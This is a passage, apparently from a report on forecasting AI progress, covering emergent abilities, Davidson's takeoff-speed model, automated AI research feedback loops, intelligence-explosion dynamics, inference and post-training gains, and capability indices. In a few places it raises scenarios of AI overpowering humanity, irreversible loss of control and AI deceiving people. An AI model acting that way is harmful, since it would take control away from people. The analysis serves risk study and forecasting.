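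In one experiment, researchers taught transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the 200 networks they trained split into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share in the successful group rose gradually as the networks got larger. The table illustrates this with invented figures, where a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed one 5 percent.

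| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size is more likely to get 5, 5, 90 and 90 percent than any other set of scores, and this looks like an ability emerging between the second and third sizes. The average over many runs would show steady progress. Zhao and colleagues add that some U-shaped curves may have the same cause. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse.

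The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous loss, so the metric does not explain the split. Zhao and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced part of each copy's last layers with different random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to zero and another scored at least 25 percent, which is the level of guessing. The loss showed the same split. A model three times as large always reached roughly the level of guessing or better on the same mixture. The groups differed mostly in whether a copy had relearned how to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, which is a modest ability. The damage was also artificial, and the result does not show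 how much full-sized models vary when developers train them from scratch.

On this account, both sides of the 2023 debate are partly wrong. The jumps reflect a real difference between two groups of runs, not an illusion produced by scoring, but the ability doesn't strictly require the model size at which a published graph shows a jump. Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum in the addition experiments, where successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. This was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a developer that had trained only one small model could easily have concluded that the ability needed a much larger one.

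This partly helps with early warning, because training many small models and looking for rare successes could reveal an ability before it becomes common. The method resembles sampling a model thousands of times to find a very small success rate, but it takes far more compute, since every sample is a whole training run. But a frontier developer trains its largest model only once, so even with a perfect forecast of the odds, it would not know whether that model will be one of the successes.

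Greater scale can also make outcomes more extreme. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues taught small models to turn statements into questions, using training examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a crude shortcut based on word order. On sentences that distinguished the two, models with three layers scored around 70 percent. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they consistently followed the shortcut. If something similar happened with a safety-relevant rule, testing one large model would be a poor guide to how another model trained by the same recipe would behave.

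*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links this variation to what happens inside models. It compares ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times during training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task required.

### Whether internal measures could give a warning

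An optimist can point out that researchers who looked inside models found gradual or earlier internal changes behind several jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an explanation of grokking in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. Researchers used this explanation to predict two new effects, which they then observed: a network can lose its general solution again, or learn it only partly.

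The difficulty is that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and only then apply it to earlier versions of the model, as the same review notes. Nanda's group knew which five frequencies to measure because it had already studied a network that could do the sums. Somebody watching the same network after 5,000 passes, without a finished copy to study, would not have known what to look for. Barak's group could reason from theory, but only because it had designed the puzzle and knew the answer.

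Nanda and colleagues say that even with the right measure they cannot predict when the jump will come, because they do not know what value the measure must reach before behaviour changes. They also relied on extensive manual work on one tiny network doing one simple task. They call for automated methods and for measures that work across tasks, and suggest that future research try to predict when a jump will come.

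Random variation may help with part of this problem. If a few small models acquire an ability by luck, researchers could study the mechanism in those models and then look for early signs of it in larger ones. None of these groups tried to forecast this way. The method would depend on the larger models using the same mechanism, and it could not work for an ability that requires a larger model than any yet trained, because no existing model would have the ability.

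## Models of how fast AI could go from useful to superhuman

Many of the forecasts described so far give the amount of compute at which an ability should appear. How much warning they give depends on how soon developers reach that amount, which may be sooner if AI does part of their research. Davidson (2023) put both effects into one model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in June 2023.

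Davidson's model estimates the length of takeoff, which he defines as the time between when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson estimates that AI at the start of takeoff could already add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

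### The gap and the speed of crossing it

Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The last two factors multiply to give the physical compute of the largest training run. If a developer triples its physical compute and finds algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

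Davidson measures the gap between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them by the ratio of the effective compute needed to train each. His best guess is that the second needs 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. He gets an estimate of about two from human brains. A brain 10 percent larger goes with roughly 5 more IQ points, and he extrapolates this, "heroically" by his own description, to a brain ten times the size. He has only loose analogies to go on, because nobody has trained either of the two systems he compares.

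Dividing the gap by the growth rate gives the length of takeoff. The table shows it in years, assuming that growth is constant.

| Gap in effective compute | Growth of 3× a year | Growth of 10× a year | Growth of 100× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000× | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 100,000,000× | 17 | 8 | 4 |

Davidson's simplest calculation uses a growth rate close to the one in the first column. It assumes that people invest more as AI becomes valuable but that AI does none of the research, and it gives about eight years.

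Later estimates of how fast effective compute is growing are higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Combined, these estimates imply that effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, fast enough to cross Davidson's central gap in about three and a half years even without help from AI. This pace may not last, since power and capital could limit the growth of compute.

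### How AI speeds up the crossing

Davidson's full model adds a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster.

Suppose AI takes over half of the research tasks. The researchers can then concentrate on the other half, so they get through at least twice as much work. If AI also does its own half far faster than people did, the total rises further, but the tasks that still need people hold it back. In general, if AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, then

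smallest speed-up = 1/(1 − *x*)

largest speed-up = 1/(1 − *x*)³

The cube comes from Davidson's guess about how much the remaining tasks hold back the rest.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

These immediate effects fade as the easier discoveries run out. Even so, with Davidson's best guesses for all the inputs, automation shortens takeoff in the full model from about 12 years to about 5.

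Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Ten years before full automation, the median time for algorithms to double in efficiency is 2.9 years. Five years before, it is still 2.4 years. It then falls to 1.2 years with two years to go, and to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, with one year to go. A forecaster who tracked the pace of progress would see little change for most of the decade before full automation.

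### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs and got a median takeoff of about three years. He then adjusted the results by judgement, giving more weight to very short takeoffs, because progress might jump, and lengthening the others by about 30 percent for delays that the model leaves out. These are his final estimates:

| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in chip and algorithm research |
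|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

He describes these probabilities as "massively in flux". They give about a one-in-five chance of a takeoff shorter than ten months and the same chance of one longer than ten years, so a planner should not rely on the median alone.

Davidson also expects superintelligence less than a year after AI can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He argues that by then there would be enough computing power for AI workers to multiply the thinking behind algorithm research more than tenfold. Algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year, so the next doubling might take a month or less. He acknowledges that discoveries may be much harder by then, or that researchers may have to wait for experiments and months-long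 training runs, but he thinks a year would probably still be enough.

### Continuous progress can still be fast

A takeoff of this kind does not require a sudden jump in ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. Progress is continuous if a small increase in compute or research brings a small increase in ability, but it is slow only if ability also changes little from year to year.

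Suppose effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold, the first tenfold increase takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After three years, two of the four tenfold increases are complete, and the second took one year. A forecaster who extrapolates from that pace expects the other two to take two years, but they take nine months. The warning would be this short even if the curves in the 2023 studies were all perfectly smooth, because their horizontal axis shows compute or model size, not time.

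Davidson presents his result partly as a reply to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual. Davidson thinks Christiano is probably right that takeoff will be continuous, but he thinks it may still be very fast. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

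The warning is also shorter than the takeoff. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI *could* readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, but the economic effects show only after businesses adopt it. If adoption takes two years and takeoff lasts three, people who watch the economy get one year of warning. Davidson thinks AI that could overpower humanity might even exist before AI adds $10 trillion a year to the economy. People who watch AI research should see the change earlier, because in the model, by the time AI can readily do 20 percent of tasks in the wider economy, it is often doing a larger share of AI research.

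### The case for a critical threshold

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that AI may cross a threshold beyond which its abilities increase very rapidly. They compare humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours and only a few times smaller. Humans have built rockets, yet chimpanzees have built nothing comparable. Someone tracking primates' abilities as their brains grew would have had little reason to expect a space programme.

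If AI development has a threshold like this, Davidson's gap could be very small. AI might go from performing less than 20 percent of cognitive tasks to performing nearly all of them within a single increase in scale, and forecasters would have no period of partial automation to learn from. The stronger circuit that Hu and colleagues suspected in their models would be a small example of such a change.

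One reply is that a slight talent for mathematics gains a chimpanzee little, so natural selection did not favor it, whereas companies train each model on mathematics and programming because even partial skill sells. Partial abilities should therefore be far more visible in AI than they were in primates. Davidson adds that AI may be much better than people at some tasks long before it matches them at others, so even a rather limited system could automate a lot of work. He finds the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing and puts the chance of a substantial one around the human level at about 6 percent. He defines a substantial jump as more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate happening all at once.

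These replies give reasons to think a sudden jump in economically useful skills is less likely, but they are weaker for an ability that no company sells or tests for. The primate comparison also gives no way to calculate where a threshold would be, so forecasters cannot use it to judge when to worry.

### Other objections to Davidson's framework

Some critics think Davidson's estimates are too fast. Trent Kannegieter, in a review published with Davidson's encouragement, gives five arguments for later median dates. Davidson himself raises what may be the best historical objection: AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts. It would be surprising if AI passed through the human range in most of the economy in less time than it took in one board game. He answers that those programs attracted less investment, mostly used older methods, and were developed without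 AI helping with the research. Also, the people who are paid to do a job differ much less in skill than all the people who play chess.

The framework also leaves out data. Training AI for a new kind of work may require examples and practice environments that take years to build, and extra compute might not make up for a shortage of them. Davidson accepts this but points out that the effect could go in either direction, because developers might also produce the data quickly.

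Others think takeoff would be faster than these estimates suggest. Davidson describes a rival model that treats intelligence as a single scale and gives a takeoff of about six months to two years. He objects that it ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, and evidence from the AI systems of 2026 supports this objection. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, even though AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

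A more basic objection is that the model assumes the algorithms of 2020 could have reached human level with enough compute. If a new idea is needed instead, the gap in effective compute is a poor guide to how close human-level AI is, because somebody could find that idea next month or decades from now. The model also cannot predict particular dangerous abilities, such as skill at deceiving people, which might appear well before AI can do every kind of work.

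If the total effective compute needed for AI that can do everything is held fixed, the model also implies that human-level AI arrives later with a small gap than with a large one, but with less warning. With a small gap, AI becomes useful only shortly before it reaches human level, so it does little to speed up research beforehand. A long wait for AI with major economic effects would therefore not guarantee a slow takeoff.

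### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Davidson had to guess how strong the feedback loop would be. By 2025 researchers had narrowed this to whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, a question that data might answer. Daniel Eth and Davidson analysed it for the research group Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite their work, note that past software improvements have not made further improvements easy enough to produce acceleration by themselves. Acceleration would need the extra feedback from better AI doing more of the research.

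Cunningham's group, most of them economists, give a condition for this loop to sustain itself:

*r* × *e* × *s* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, or how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The strength of AI's help, *e*, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. How strongly the index responds to algorithmic efficiency is *s*. The group estimates *s* at 6.5 from the relationship between compute and index scores, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. It sets *r* to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

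With these values, each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and it leads to another doubling only if those points double research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

The group then makes a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave engineers no clearly measurable help. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic said that a similarly recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about half, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and the effect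 eventually stops.

The group thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the gain seems to be rising. If the first eight points had added 3 percent each, the last eight would have needed to add about 15 percent each to reach the same total. So the average could be well below the threshold even if the latest models had already reached it.

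The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that overall algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would exceed it. In a July 2026 note on the paper, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

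### What AI companies reported in 2026

Companies have the best data on this loop because they use new models on their own research first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from getting code snippets from chatbots to using agents that write whole files. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. They also report the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which is a more informative measure. That share rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August.

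However, Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because by Davidson's formulas, automating 26 percent of research tasks should speed research up by a factor of between about 1.4 and 2.5, and the upper figure needs almost unlimited AI labour. The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to the pace of research than the share of tasks it automates, because writing code is only part of research. If it were all of research, automating 80 percent of it would have made progress at least five times as fast.

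The 26 percent figure does not show that takeoff in AI research has begun by Davidson's definition, which puts the start at 20 percent, because the two measures differ. Anthropic counts work at one company and supplies the figures itself, while Davidson's measure covers all research on chips and algorithms and is based on whether AI could replace the people doing it. But the rise in Anthropic's figure took only about six months, so a warning system that reviewed it once a year could have missed most of it.

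AI agents did less well in a test on a public problem. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people had already achieved a 33-fold improvement in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that the agents made only small contributions. They started from a heavily optimised version, so most of the easy gains had already been made. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats AI research as an orchard in which agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If that continues, a burst of AI discoveries may be a poor guide to how long the progress will last.

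### Evidence for and against an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues take the possibility of much faster progress more seriously. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less.

The cited estimates of *r* in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Once AI does all of the research, any value above 1 makes progress accelerate, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

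The condition that nothing else gets in the way is hard to meet. Training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. The limited data also suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and researchers don't know whether they do. Small experiments sometimes predict large runs well, as scaling laws show, but some algorithmic improvements may only work at large scale.

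Chan and colleagues conclude that gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite Cunningham's group for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The conclusion is still notable because researchers at two leading companies put their names to it.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI can check its own work quickly in programming and mathematics, so it may improve rapidly there while abilities that depend on slow or messy feedback lag behind. Some gains are also limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as fast. Either effect could cause AI research to speed up and then slow down before AI becomes superhuman at most tasks. But a narrow system might also discover a much more efficient way of learning,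 which would quickly make progress broad.

These possibilities make it hard to decide when to raise the alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One remarked that red lines have less to do with the explosion people fear as they become more concrete.

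### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how sudden such an explosion could be. Many models describe progress with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*r*

Here *A* is a measure of AI's ability or efficiency, *k* is a constant, and *r* is an exponent rather than the return to research. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, although each AI system must finish designing and training its successor before the successor can contribute. If the time this takes, which he calls the generation time, cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so *A* stays finite.

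Growth can still be faster than exponential. If an AI adds the square of its current ability to its ability every three months, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and finally 1,806 in a year. Developers who test each generation get only four results in that year, and the last system is 43 times as capable as the one before it. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

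## December 2023 onwards: gains that training compute does not show

Davidson's model of takeoff counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The forecasting studies of 2023 mostly did not, because they plotted scores against model size or the compute used in the main training run. Developers can also get better results by improving a finished model, letting it compute for longer on each question, or finding training methods that need fewer operations. A forecaster can allow for such gains if they build up steadily, but if many arrive together, a curve that fitted every earlier model will suddenly be too low, as happened at the end of 2024.

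### Improving a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure gains from post-training in terms of training compute. They take a model trained with compute *C*, improve it, and record its new score. They then estimate *C*′, the training compute that an unimproved model would need to reach that score.

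compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Its main training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and learning to use the tools added less than 0.1%. It beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those tests was at least 20. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, although it had a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

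When no such comparison exists, the researchers have to interpolate. For example, a better way of training a model to check mathematical solutions raised scores by 8 points, while using 200 times the training compute raised them by 20. If scores rise in line with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the training compute.

The table gives some of their other estimates. Scaffolding is software that divides up a task and passes results between copies of a model.

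| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: a few solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | None | 5–50× |
| Prompting: written-out reasoning | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10× |
| Tools: a web browser | Over 13 on one set of questions | 0.01% | 1× |
| Scaffolding: an agent that searches through many attempts | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80× |
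| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific texts | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | 10% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1× |

Most of the gains exceed 5. If compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a gain of 5 equals 14 months of that growth, and a gain of 20 equals about 26 months.

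OpenAI's forecast of March 2023 used the HumanEval benchmark. On that benchmark, GPT-3.5 with this scaffolding beat GPT-4 with basic prompting, although GPT-3.5 probably took about a tenth of the training compute. So even if OpenAI's curve predicted GPT-4's score correctly, it could overstate the compute needed to reach that score by a factor of ten.

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the developers of a technique may have picked tests that suit it. The gain can also be very large just because extra training barely improves scores on a test. The figure of 3,900 comes from human judges' preferences, which the fine-tuning optimised. When the researchers repeated the estimate for written-out reasoning with newer models, they found smaller gains.

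The measure also fails where it would matter most to a forecaster. Researchers had connected GPT-4 to the internet and to laboratory robots, and the resulting agent could plan and carry out chemical syntheses. A language model without these tools cannot do this at all, so there is no curve to read *C*′ from.

### More computing for each answer

Several of these techniques use more computing each time the model answers, a stage called inference. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, worked out how much training compute this can replace. They expected these exchange rates for models like GPT-4:

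| Kind of task | Extra computing per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100× | About 10× |
| Tasks with a series of reasoning steps or separable parts | 100–1,000× | About 100× |
| Tasks with cheap automatic checks, such as coding and formal proofs | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

The exchange does not work for questions that depend on specific knowledge, because thinking for longer does not supply a missing fact.

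Spending a thousand times more compute on a single answer can be affordable. As a rule of thumb, an answer takes about the square root of the training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 10¹² FLOP to answer. A thousand times that is only a billionth of the training compute. A company with millions of users cannot pay for this on every question, but a safety team or an attacker with one important question can. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that much stronger versions of public models would probably exist but would cost too much to offer at scale.

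Later models show roughly the same trade-off between training and inference compute on ordinary tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model had to produce about 14 times as many tokens to match one trained with ten times as much compute.

### More learning from each operation

Better training methods improve the scores models reach at every level of compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted scaling laws to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

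That range widens quickly. After three years, a developer needs 23 times less compute to reach the same performance at the central estimate, 6 times less at the slow end, and nearly 150 times less at the fast end. So even if forecasters knew exactly how much compute a model would use in three years, their estimates of the compute needed to match it with today's methods could differ by a factor of 25.

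Later estimates have not settled how large these gains are. Cunningham and colleagues list yearly gains of threefold and tenfold, which would compound to factors of 27 and 1,000 over three years.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. People had been prompting models to do this since 2022, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 good at it.

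Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces OpenAI's graphs of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. The scores rose steadily with both the compute OpenAI used for post-training and the compute o1 used on each question. The studies of 2023 had not plotted progress against either.

Measuring the size of the change requires a scale that covers both old and new models. Most benchmarks don't, because they are too hard for the old models or too easy for the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, the method Truong and colleagues borrowed from school exams, to combine many benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a single exam question and estimates the benchmark difficulties and model abilities that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

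Epoch AI currently uses 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It first rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, for example, 40 percent becomes 20 percent, because guessing would score 25 percent and the model gained 15 of the remaining 75 points. If a model has several settings, Epoch uses its best result on each benchmark, so the index includes much of the gain from extra inference compute. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

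The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, R1, a reasoning model built on the same main training run, so the two allow an unusually clean comparison. In Epoch AI's table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7. That gain came from post-training and longer answers, and the two models would be at almost the same place on a graph's training compute axis. By contrast, OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 the next order of magnitude in scale, but it scored 137.6, five points below the full version of o1, which had come out two months earlier.

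### A jump and a steeper slope

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90 percent. To see what kind of change this was, suppose that somebody had extended the old trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, at 8 points a year. These are the results, using the scores that Epoch published in September 2026:

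| Model | Release | Old trend | Actual score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 133.9 | 142.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 139.1 | 150.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 141.8 | 155.1 | 13.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 145.8 | 162.5 | 16.7 |

If there had only been a one-off jump, the gap would have stayed at about 9 points. If only the slope had changed, the gap would have been about 3 points in December 2024 and grown from there. The gap was large from the start and nearly doubled over the next 18 months, so there was both a jump and a change in slope.

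Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reached the same conclusion more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of ability, then checked how well each predicted later data, up to six months ahead. On three of the measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. But several curves that accelerate gradually did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

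The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts on it and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of earlier data, so a change in trend could be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress on tasks that a computer cannot check may not have sped up as much.

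The size of the acceleration depends on which earlier period it is measured against. The best score rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The old slope of 8 points a year therefore comes largely from gains up to GPT-4, and Epoch warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. A forecaster who had used only the year after GPT-4's release would have expected almost no progress.

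### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR's time horizon measures ability in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them so that it knows how long each takes. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

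success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, an agent would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people. It is also an average, and results vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect forecast of the horizon, a safety team would not know which tasks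 fall into which group.

The horizon doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026), using a revised set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days in data since 2023 and 89 days in data since 2024. Faster doubling leaves much less time for warning. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours requires about 7.4 doublings, which would take a little over four years at 207 days each and less than two years at 89 days each.

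METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index both show progress speeding up in 2024, but they are not independent evidence. METR's results are one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, and both measures contain a lot of programming. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 in its index, five months before the first reasoning models, and to October 2024 in METR's horizon, where it finds an acceleration of 40 percent. The earlier date may partly reflect the method, because fitting two connected lines to data that contain a jump can place the bend before the jump.

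In 2026 models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the January revision increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

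A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that all 31 long tasks take 12 hours, that *β* is 1, and that only these tasks determine the result. The formula then gives the horizon from the number of tasks an agent completes:

| Long tasks completed | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 17 of 31 | 15 hours |
| 20 of 31 | 22 hours |
| 25 of 31 | 50 hours |
| 31 of 31 | No limit |

In this range, a few lucky successes or faulty tasks can double the estimate. The difference between 17 and 25 completed tasks corresponds to about five months of progress at the 89-day rate. Once agents reach this range, the horizon cannot show whether progress has sped up, slowed down or jumped.

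Epoch AI's index has no fixed ceiling because the institute keeps adding harder benchmarks to the nearly 40 it launched with, but this depends on somebody building tests that the best models fail. The additions have changed older models' scores only slightly. GPT-5.2, for example, moved from 152.0 in one edition to 153.3 in a later one.

### Whether anyone saw the change coming

Some researchers foresaw the cause of the acceleration. Villalobos and Atkinson wrote in July 2023, 14 months before o1, that extra inference should let developers imitate a model larger than any in existence. Davidson and colleagues expected cheap post-training improvements to keep coming. Neither group predicted when the pace would change or by how much. Villalobos and Atkinson also expected companies to keep inference cheap in the models they offered widely, but reasoning models soon became ordinary commercial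 products.

The forecasting formulas of 2023 could not have predicted the break, because they had no term for reinforcement learning or for the compute used to run a model. Methods that extrapolate from release dates would also have missed it, because they assume a steady pace. Epoch's two lines fit well in hindsight, but nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before any existed.

The new trend took time to become clear after the break. In December 2024 the two best reasoning models in Epoch's table were o1-mini and o1, released three months apart and separated by 6 points. Extending the line through them gives a best score of about 176 for June 2026. Treating o1 as a one-off jump, followed by a return to 8 points a year, gives 154. The actual best score was 162.5. The frontier has stayed close to a straight line of about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by the end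 of 2025 a forecaster had enough models to roughly predict the June 2026 score.

It is unclear how long that line can continue. Epoch AI, replying to Ord's view that a higher cost per answer will be a lasting burden, points out that the price of any given ability falls quickly, but also that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. Developers are still adding capacity to run agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity in general, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

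### A possible second acceleration

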